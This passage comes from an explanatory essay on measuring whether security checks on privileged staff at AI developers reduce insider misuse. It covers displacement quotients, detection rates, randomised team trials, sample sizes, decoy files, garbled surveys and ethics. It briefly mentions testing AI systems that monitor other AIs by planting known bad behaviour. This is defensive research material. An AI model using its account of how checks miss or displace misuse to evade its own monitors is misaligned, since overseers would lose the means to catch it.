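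Other research has mostly found the same. An evaluation of a British regeneration programme examined 383 areas bordering those the programme had targeted, and found a spillover benefit in 23 per cent of them and displacement in only 2 per cent. EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), from a European crime prevention network, concludes that spillover benefits and offenders giving up often outweigh displacement. In an example closer to office work, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no sign of an increase in other crimes the offenders might have switched to.

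Spillover benefits probably occur because offenders don't know exactly where a check ends. An engineer who learns that the company reviews some logs may assume that it reviews them all. There is less evidence of such benefits in workplaces and schools. The restaurant study found a hint of one, but the 36-school trial found none among pupils who weren't subject to testing.

Displacement may be more common at an AI developer than in these reviews, because an engineer may already use a dozen systems and can switch between them more easily than a burglar can get to know a new neighbourhood. Guerette also warns that some displacement is undetectable, because offenders may move to places without data or to crimes that people seldom report.

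### Measuring how much moved

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a simple measure called the weighted displacement quotient. It uses counts of incidents from three places: the checked area A, a nearby area B where the misuse might go, and a control area C that the check shouldn't affect. With 1 for the period before the check and 2 for the period after it, the quotient is

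(B2/C2 − B1/C1) / (A2/C2 − A1/C1)

The top measures the change in the nearby area and the bottom the change in the checked area, both relative to the control.

Suppose a developer starts reviewing logs on one system. Incidents there fall from 40 to 20, incidents on a similar unchecked system rise from 20 to 28, and the control stays at 200. The top of the fraction is 28/200 − 20/200, or 0.04, and the bottom is 20/200 − 40/200, or −0.1. The quotient is −0.4, so 40 per cent of the incidents prevented on the first system moved to the second. The developer still has 12 fewer incidents overall.

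The control matters because misuse may be changing everywhere. If incidents in the control had risen from 200 to 280, the increase from 20 to 28 on the unchecked system would have matched the general trend. The quotient would then be zero, which would give no evidence of displacement.

A quotient of −1 means all the misuse moved, and anything below −1 means the check increased misuse overall. If incidents on the unchecked system had risen from 20 to 45, with the control still at 200, the quotient would be −1.25. A positive quotient indicates a spillover benefit. If incidents on the unchecked system had instead fallen from 20 to 16, the quotient would be 0.2, meaning that this fall was a fifth as large as the one on the checked system. A quotient above 1 means the unchecked system improved more than the checked one.

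A positive quotient is a good sign only if misuse has fallen on the checked system. If incidents rose from 40 to 50 on the checked system and from 20 to 25 on the other, the quotient would still be positive, at 0.5.

The quotient doesn't allow for chance. In the main example, a rise from 20 to 28 or more would happen about one time in seven even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, so the evidence that anything moved is weak. The result can also depend on which areas and periods are chosen. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) applied the measure to the redevelopment of American housing estates. The results for Washington consistently showed a spillover benefit, but those for Milwaukee varied, and some showed displacement.

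Differences in detection are a more serious problem for AI developers. Suppose a company detects half of all misuse on the checked system but only a tenth on the other, and 40 acts of misuse move from the first to the second. Recorded incidents fall by 20 on the checked system and rise by four on the other. If the control stays steady, the quotient is −0.2, and the company might conclude that only a fifth of the misuse that left the checked system moved to the other, when all of it did.

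The quotient also counts every incident equally. If 20 people stopped running side businesses on a model and eight started reading users' conversations, the quotient would be −0.4. That would look like a success, but many users would consider the company worse than before. Guerette calls displacement "malign" when it leads to more serious harm and "benign" when it leads to less.

### What could move at an AI developer

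Without published figures from AI developers, the best guide to displacement is who would want to switch and what it would cost them.

The easiest switch is probably to another system that holds the same data. If a company keeps users' conversations on a support system with good logs and copies them to a testing system with poor ones, staff with access to both can snoop through the testing system instead. A company could reduce this risk by applying the same checks wherever it keeps the same data. For model weights, it can also keep every copy on a small number of well-monitored servers, which leaves a thief fewer alternative routes.

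Misuse is less likely to move from employees to contractors when people act for themselves. An engineer who gives up a side business can't easily become a contractor to continue it. But an intelligence agency can recruit whoever has the access it wants, and may prefer a contractor if the company rescreens only its own employees. Checks should therefore be based on a person's access, whether they are an employee or a contractor.

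Few engineers would change employers just to read strangers' conversations, but an agency planning years ahead can choose which developer to target. If the best-protected developer becomes too hard to target, the agency may turn to one with weaker checks and a model that is nearly as capable. The draft SL5 standard could cause this shift if only some developers adopted it. Minimum checks shared by all developers would leave fewer easy targets, although an agency could still try to steal the model from outside.

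## How to measure the effect at an AI developer

A company only records the misuse it discovers. The number of recorded cases therefore depends on two things:

recorded cases = true cases × detection probability

Suppose staff commit ten acts of misuse a year and the company discovers 20 per cent of them. It then introduces checks that halve misuse to five acts and double the detection rate to 40 per cent. The company records two cases a year both before and after the change, even though the checks worked. If the checks had only doubled detection, recorded cases would have risen to four, and managers might have thought the checks had increased misuse.

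The number of recorded cases alone can't show whether checks reduce misuse, because it depends on both how often misuse happens and how much of it is detected. Two recorded cases could mean five acts with 40 per cent detection, ten acts with 20 per cent, or 40 acts with 5 per cent. The company needs a second measurement that doesn't depend on how much it checks.

### What security teams measure now

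Few insider-risk programmes measure their effect. INSA's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022) reports an informal survey of practitioners in which only 32 per cent said they could determine whether their programme was effective. More than half said they were working on a way to do so.

The usual metrics are also easy to interpret as success. Trzeciak (2024), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of a Cyber Insider Threat Mitigation Program*, lists a fall in detected incidents as a sign of prevention and a rise in reports to the programme as a sign of detection. Either interpretation can be reasonable, but a team that chooses between them after seeing the figures can claim success whether the figures rise or fall.

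INSA describes an imaginary company that notices more staff trying to connect removable drives to its computers. The company clarifies its policy and trains people, attempts fall by 25 per cent, and the drop is credited to the programme. But the company acted because attempts were unusually high, so they might have fallen anyway. Carnegie Mellon University's slides *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2017) mention a large drop in non-work browsing after monitored staff had to sign a notice about the monitoring. The notice may well have deterred them, but some could have started browsing on their phones instead.

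Newer evidence has similar problems. DTEX (2025), which sells insider-risk software, cites a survey based on 8,306 interviews as showing that companies with a programme are "seeing clear results". The average time to contain an incident fell from 86 days to 81, but faster containment doesn't show that fewer people misused their access. The interviews were also with IT and security staff, who have some interest in the programmes looking useful.

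### Estimating how much the checks miss

Economists have faced the same problem with corporate fraud. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies, and its former clients then faced much closer scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and investors. If those companies had been about as honest as others, any extra fraud found among them would normally have stayed hidden.

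The comparison suggests that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. The estimate is an upper bound, because even intense scrutiny misses some fraud. Dyck and colleagues counted only fraud that began before the scrutiny did, so deterrence couldn't affect the result.

An AI developer could do this more cleanly by choosing staff at random, perhaps 400 of them. Outside specialists would then thoroughly reread the logs of those staff from the previous year, when nobody knew the logs would be reread. Suppose routine reviews had found four acts of misuse in those logs, and the specialists find the same four and eight more. The routine reviews then detected at most a third of the misuse. This estimate would be better than none, but with only 12 acts it would be very uncertain (the confidence interval runs from about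 10 to 65 per cent).

The company would need separate estimates for different kinds of misuse. Dyck and colleagues got figures from 29 to 52 per cent depending on how they defined misconduct, and the estimates for snooping and sabotage could easily differ by more.

### A trial by teams

A company that knew the detection probability could estimate how much misuse there is, but it would need a randomised trial to find out what caused a change. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, reviews eleven families of research method and considers field experiments the only one that supports causal claims about behaviour. Le recommends assigning whole teams or departments, since colleagues talk to each other. In 2009, Cashman and colleagues called for trials of this type for drug testing, but the later Cochrane search found none.

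Suppose a developer has 2,000 people with privileged access, in 100 teams of 20, and each person currently has a 10 per cent chance of a log review in a year. A lottery picks 50 teams for a 50 per cent chance, while the other 50 stay at 10 per cent. This compares the higher rate with the company's existing practice, as Le advises, rather than with no checks. If the company wants to cover everybody eventually, it can add 25 teams every six months in a random order and use the teams still waiting as the comparison. Managers are more likely to accept a staggered trial, but it can't measure long-run effects once every team has joined, and people who know their turn is coming may change their behaviour early.

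A Brazilian experiment shows that such trials are possible on a large scale. In *Audit risk and rent extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) studied a policy that temporarily raised the annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points for randomly chosen local governments. The share of audited resources involved in procurement corruption fell by about 10 percentage points. Because this was a share of what auditors examined, more audits didn't automatically raise it. The study found no evidence of a change in health care quality or in compliance with the rules for cash transfers, so a developer should measure snooping, side businesses and theft separately and not assume that they rise and fall together.

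News of the checks can spread between the groups. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, another study of Brazil, found that past audits also affected corruption in neighbouring municipalities with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about them. Suppose the extra reviews cut misuse in the checked teams from eight acts to four, and worried colleagues in the other teams cut theirs from eight to six. Comparing the two groups would show a fall of a third, from six to four, although the true effect was a half. Assigning entire offices to each group would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

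The company also has to decide in advance how to count people who move between teams. If four engineers with side businesses transfer from checked teams to unchecked ones, an analysis by current team would show four fewer offenders in the checked group and four more in the comparison group. Counting everyone in the group where the lottery first put them prevents transfers from creating a false effect. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

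Staff who leave are harder to study, because the company can't observe them afterwards. Any misuse before they left should stay in the results, and the company should publish how many people left each group and how often they had misused access. Otherwise it could mistake a change in who works there for deterrence, as in the earlier example where 40 high-risk people left. New staff need a separate analysis, since the checks may have influenced who applied.

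Staff turnover can change the size of trial groups even within a few months. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues divided almost 20,000 employees of a Californian health system into five groups, and each group's size varied between about 3,700 and 3,950 over the study. They excluded inactive accounts, which was reasonable because people who have left can't click on a phishing link. But checks may cause some staff to leave, so a trial of checks that excluded leavers could miss that effect.

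### The same audit for every group

Independent auditors should measure misuse by examining the same share of logs from every group, without knowing which group the logs come from. The trial shouldn't rely on what the checks find, because more checks will tend to uncover more misuse. The people who run the checks shouldn't see the audit's findings or know whose logs it covers, because they might then give those staff extra attention. In Olken's road study, engineers similarly dug up samples in all the villages, and the call-centre company kept calling donors even where it had stopped passing on the results.

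The audit can miss some misuse and still measure the effect, as long as it detects the same share in both groups. If there are ten acts of misuse in one group and five in the other, an audit that detects 60 per cent would find about six and three, which is still a fall of half. But if people who are reviewed often learn to hide their misuse, the audit will detect a smaller share of it in their group, and the checks will look more effective than they are.

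A developer could test for this by planting known cases. Delaney and colleagues want developers that use AI to monitor other AI systems to report what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitor flags. To test its audit of staff in the same way, a developer could have authorised testers in both groups carry out 50 scripted acts of misuse. If the auditors found 30, their detection probability would be about 60 per cent, with a confidence interval from 45 to 74 per cent. Scripted acts resemble what the testers can imagine, so the result may overstate the chance of catching a trained spy.

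The auditors should also examine contractors' accounts and systems that the checks don't cover, such as test servers and support tools. Otherwise, the checks could appear to reduce misuse when they had only displaced it. The displacement quotient from the previous section would also be more trustworthy with figures from this audit than with the company's own counts, provided that the logs on the unchecked systems are about as good as those on the checked ones. The company may have to improve those logs first, preferably some time before the trial, because staff who notice new logging could mistake it for a new check.

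### Separating deterrence from removal

A check can reduce misuse by deterring people or by catching them. The company can separate these effects by varying what it tells staff independently of how often it checks them. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) used a similar design with over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Both the audits and the letters increased the income that people reported themselves, but not the income that employers and banks reported for them.

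At the imaginary developer, half the teams at each review rate could learn their exact rate, while the others learn only that the company reviews logs at random. The results might look like this:

| Acts of misuse per 100 people a year | 10% chance of review | 50% chance of review |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know only that reviews happen | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Staff know their exact rate | 5.0 | 3.0 |

More reviews reduce misuse by 0.5 when staff don't know about the increase, mostly through removal, and by 2.0 when they do. The difference of about 1.5 is deterrence from knowing the rate. This doesn't separate the two effects perfectly, because staff who aren't told about the increase will gradually notice that colleagues are getting reviewed more often. Telling people their risk is only 10 per cent might also encourage misuse by some who had feared it was higher.

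A simpler method is to look at the weeks between the announcement and the first review. No review has removed anyone's access by then, so removal can't explain a fall in misuse compared with the other teams. People leaving when they hear the news could explain it, which is another reason to keep track of who leaves. The company could also postpone removal for minor offences until the trial ends, as the hospital in the email experiment did with discipline, but it couldn't responsibly do this for anyone who might steal a model's weights.

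### How many people the trial needs

The size of the trial depends mainly on how common the misuse is. Let a be the yearly rate of misuse per person without the extra checks, and b the rate with them. The number of person-years needed in each group (one person observed for one year is one person-year) is approximately

n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of finding an effect of the assumed size. The formula also assumes that acts of misuse occur independently at a steady rate, that the groups are equally large, that the lottery assigns individuals, and that the audit finds every act.

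Suppose one person in 1,000 commits a grave act each year without the checks (a = 0.001), and the checks halve this rate (b = 0.0005). Each group would need about 47,000 person-years, so a developer with 1,000 people in each group would have to run the trial for about 47 years. If minor violations occur at a rate of five per 100 people a year, detecting a halving takes about 940 person-years per group, and the same developer could finish in under a year.

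In both cases, the expected number of acts is about 47 in one group and 24 in the other. The difficulty with grave misuse is therefore the time it takes for enough of it to happen, and better statistics can do little to shorten that time.

These numbers would be higher in practice. If the audit finds only 60 per cent of acts, the 940 person-years become about 1,570. Assigning teams instead of individuals raises the requirement further, because teammates tend to behave alike. The usual correction is to multiply by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is team size and r measures how similar teammates are, from 0 to 1. With teams of 20 and an r of 0.02, the requirement rises by 38 per cent to about 2,170 person-years per group, or just over two years at the imaginary developer.

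The assumed size of the effect matters even more. If the checks reduced minor violations by a quarter, about as much as the 36-school trial found for drug use, the formula would give 4,400 person-years per group before these corrections. Repeat offending also breaks the assumption that acts are independent, so counting people who offend at least once is safer than counting acts. In the hospital study, Jiang and colleagues recorded an average of more than three repeat violations for each unwarned employee who offended again.

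Ho and colleagues estimated that their phishing trial needed 2,693 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They had about 3,950 in each group. Groups of this size were large enough because clicking on a simulated phishing email is common, and 56 per cent of employees did it at least once in eight months.

### What zero incidents proves

Many developers will have no known serious incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are secure. By the rule of three, if no incidents occur in n person-years, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly rate is about 3/n. With zero incidents in 2,000 person-years, the rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent a year, or three incidents a year among 2,000 people.

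The 3 comes from finding the highest rate at which a clean record would still be plausible. If the rate is a per person-year, the chance of no incidents in n person-years is e^(−na), which falls to 5 per cent when na is about 3. At one incident per 1,000 person-years, a rate that would worry most developers, there would still be about a 14 per cent chance of no incidents in 2,000 person-years. To rule out a rate above one per 10,000 person-years, a company would need 30,000 person-years without an incident.

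This assumes that the company would have discovered every incident. If it discovers only 20 per cent, a clean record gives an upper limit on the incident rate of 0.75 per cent a year, or 15 incidents annually among 2,000 people. A regulator can therefore conclude very little from a clean record unless the developer also reports its probability of detecting an incident.

### Minor violations as a substitute

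A single company cannot measure grave misuse directly, so it will probably have to count something more common. It might count how often staff open users' conversations without a support ticket, try to reach restricted files, or run private jobs on an unreleased model. Companies already do something similar in phishing simulations, where they use clicks on harmless emails to estimate how staff would respond to real attacks.

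It is much less clear whether minor violations predict grave misuse. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a review of the monitoring literature, reports that careless insiders are the largest group, while deliberate ones are much rarer but able to do more harm. If most minor violations come from careless people, a clearer policy could halve the violations without changing the number of thieves. A foreign agent may follow small rules carefully to avoid attention, and could have a better record than an honest but careless colleague.

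A developer could look back at the records of people who later committed serious misuse and compare them with those of colleagues in similar jobs. If the offenders had more minor violations beforehand, that would support treating minor violations as a warning sign. It wouldn't show that reducing minor violations also reduces serious misuse, because the minor violations may not cause it.

The best substitutes are probably acts that a thief would have to commit first, such as trying to reach the weights without authorisation or copying unusual amounts of data. These acts are rarer than lapses in paperwork, so the trial would have to be larger, but a fall in them would be more reassuring.

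Decoys can make attempted misuse easier to observe. The company might place a file that looks like a copy of the weights on a shared server and see who tries to open it. This would suit a type of insider whom Gelman and colleagues describe as waiting for an opportunity. But the results would depend heavily on how tempting the decoy was. In the phishing trial, click rates ranged from under 2 per cent for one email to about 31 per cent for another, while training lowered the rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. A company that used a tempting decoy in January and a dull one in June could easily report a large fall in attempts that its checks did not cause. Both groups in a trial should therefore face the same decoys at the same time.

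### Pooling data across developers

If ten developers each had 2,000 people with privileged access and ran the same trial, each group in the trial would gain 10,000 person-years every year. Together, the developers could detect a halving of grave misuse in a little under five years, instead of 47. Other industries already pool such information. US airlines report their alcohol tests, and the nuclear regulator publishes results from every plant.

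The confidential risk reports that Delaney and colleagues propose could provide some of the data, since a count of staff at each level of access gives the denominator for a misuse rate. Regulators would be well placed to combine the figures because they would receive the reports.

However, adding up these reports as they stand would repeat the original problem. Suppose one developer has eight acts of misuse and discovers half of them, while another has 20 and discovers a tenth. The first would report four cases and the second two, so the more secure developer would look worse. Developers would also learn that looking less carefully improves their figures. A regulator would need every developer to use the same definitions, report how many logs it reviewed, and test its detection with planted cases.

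Companies differ in their staff, models and security, so comparing one that checks a lot with one that checks little would be weak evidence, even with perfect reporting. A better design would be for each company to randomly assign its own teams to more or less checking, and for the regulator to combine the differences found within companies. Pooled data may also identify individuals, since a description like "one contractor with access to the weights" can be enough. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing only industry totals.

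### Asking staff

Surveys can reveal misuse that doesn't appear in logs, but people won't answer honestly if their answers could be traced to them. The traditional solution is randomised response, in which each person secretly rolls a die, says yes automatically if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. Nobody can tell whether an individual yes is an admission, but a researcher can work out the overall rate. However, nervous people ignore the die and say no. Once enough of them do this, a yes becomes incriminating again, and even more people say no.

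*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a better method in phone surveys of 2,245 workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The method, called hard garbling, automatically records a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the person said. It protects workers without requiring them to follow any instructions. When asked directly, 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment by their supervisor. Hard garbling increased reports of physical harassment by 290 per cent and reports of sexual harassment, which started from a similarly low level, by 271 per cent.

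If the survey changes a share g of the answers to yes and a share r of the final answers are yes, the share who really meant yes is

(r − g) / (1 − g)

If 20 per cent of answers are garbled and 24 per cent are recorded as yes, the true figure is 5 per cent. In a survey of 500 people, asking directly would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points if everybody told the truth. Garbling each answer independently would raise it to nearly 5 points, about as large as the figure itself. Boudreau and colleagues reduce this noise by fixing the number of garbled answers in advance. Garbling exactly 100 of the 500 answers brings the margin back to about 2 points, but gives slightly weaker protection if the data leak.

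This method should work best if staff are asked about their colleagues. The workers in Bangladesh were victims and could gain from reporting honestly, but an engineer with a side business gains nothing by confessing, and a foreign agent certainly won't confess. A developer could ask whether people have seen somebody use privileged access for a private purpose in the past six months. Several people may have seen the same act, so the answers can't show the total number of incidents, but comparing the checked and unchecked groups would still be useful. Both groups need the method's protection, because people under frequent review could otherwise be more afraid to report misuse, which would make the checks seem to reduce it even if they didn't.

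### Consent and privacy

In a trial, the checks have to be a condition of access, because staff with something to hide would refuse voluntary ones. If 100 of the 2,000 staff were misusing access, and 50 of them refused to take part along with 50 others, the rate of misuse among the rest would be 2.6 per cent instead of 5. The trial would then need to be almost twice as large, and it would leave out the people who are most important to study. Participation in the survey can still be voluntary.

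According to Gelman and colleagues, a Maine law enacted in 2026 requires employers to tell staff when monitoring happens, what type it is, what data it collects and why, and to mention it in job interviews. New York also requires advance notice. Keeping a group unaware of the checks would therefore be illegal in some places, so the design above varies only how much detail people get beyond a general notice.

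Some parts of a trial may involve deception, such as decoys. Le thinks this needs ethics approval and a debriefing afterwards, and that approval alone isn't an ethical argument. Researchers should state the harm they impose, the benefit they expect and the principle that justifies accepting that harm for that benefit. A decoy file will put some curious but honest people under suspicion. One answer would be to use the results only in group totals and never to discipline anyone, unless they try to take the file out of the company.

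A developer that collected detailed logs for a security trial could also end up using them to rank engineers by productivity. Gelman and colleagues describe how France's data protection regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million in 2023, after the company used handheld scanners to monitor how fast people worked. The developer should rule out such reuse in writing, replace names with codes before the auditors see the logs, and delete the research copy when the trial ends. The auditors would also see some of what users had typed, so they should start with records of who opened what and read a conversation only when those records look suspicious.

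Ho and colleagues' trial had the advantage that employees knew their results would not affect their jobs. A company can't promise that in a trial of misuse, because it has to act if the audit uncovers a theft. It can promise to act only above a threshold announced beforehand and applied equally in both groups. Misuse still counts in the results even if the offender loses access the same day.

### Leaving a group less checked

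Using a comparison group can expose other people to harm, as the hospital email experiment shows. While the trial ran, many of the unwarned employees went on opening patients' records without permission, and 27 per cent of these repeat violations came within ten days of the employee's first. A warning would probably have prevented most of them. The ethics board exempted the study because the researchers saw no identifiable information, but that doesn't settle whether the trial was fair to the patients whose records were opened. At an AI developer, the people harmed could be users whose conversations somebody reads.

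A trial is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the extra checks work and the company can't yet afford them for everyone. Choosing who gets them by lottery is then at least as fair as letting managers choose, and nobody gets less protection than before. Safeguards with an obvious benefit, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the model weights, should still cover every team throughout the trial.

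An outside committee could review the results halfway through and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. The hospital could have done this, because the difference between its two groups was large enough to be obvious well before the end. Cases of grave misuse would almost always be too few for the committee to make that judgment, so it would need the authority to stop the trial after a single serious incident in the less-checked group, even though one incident proves almost nothing about the checks.
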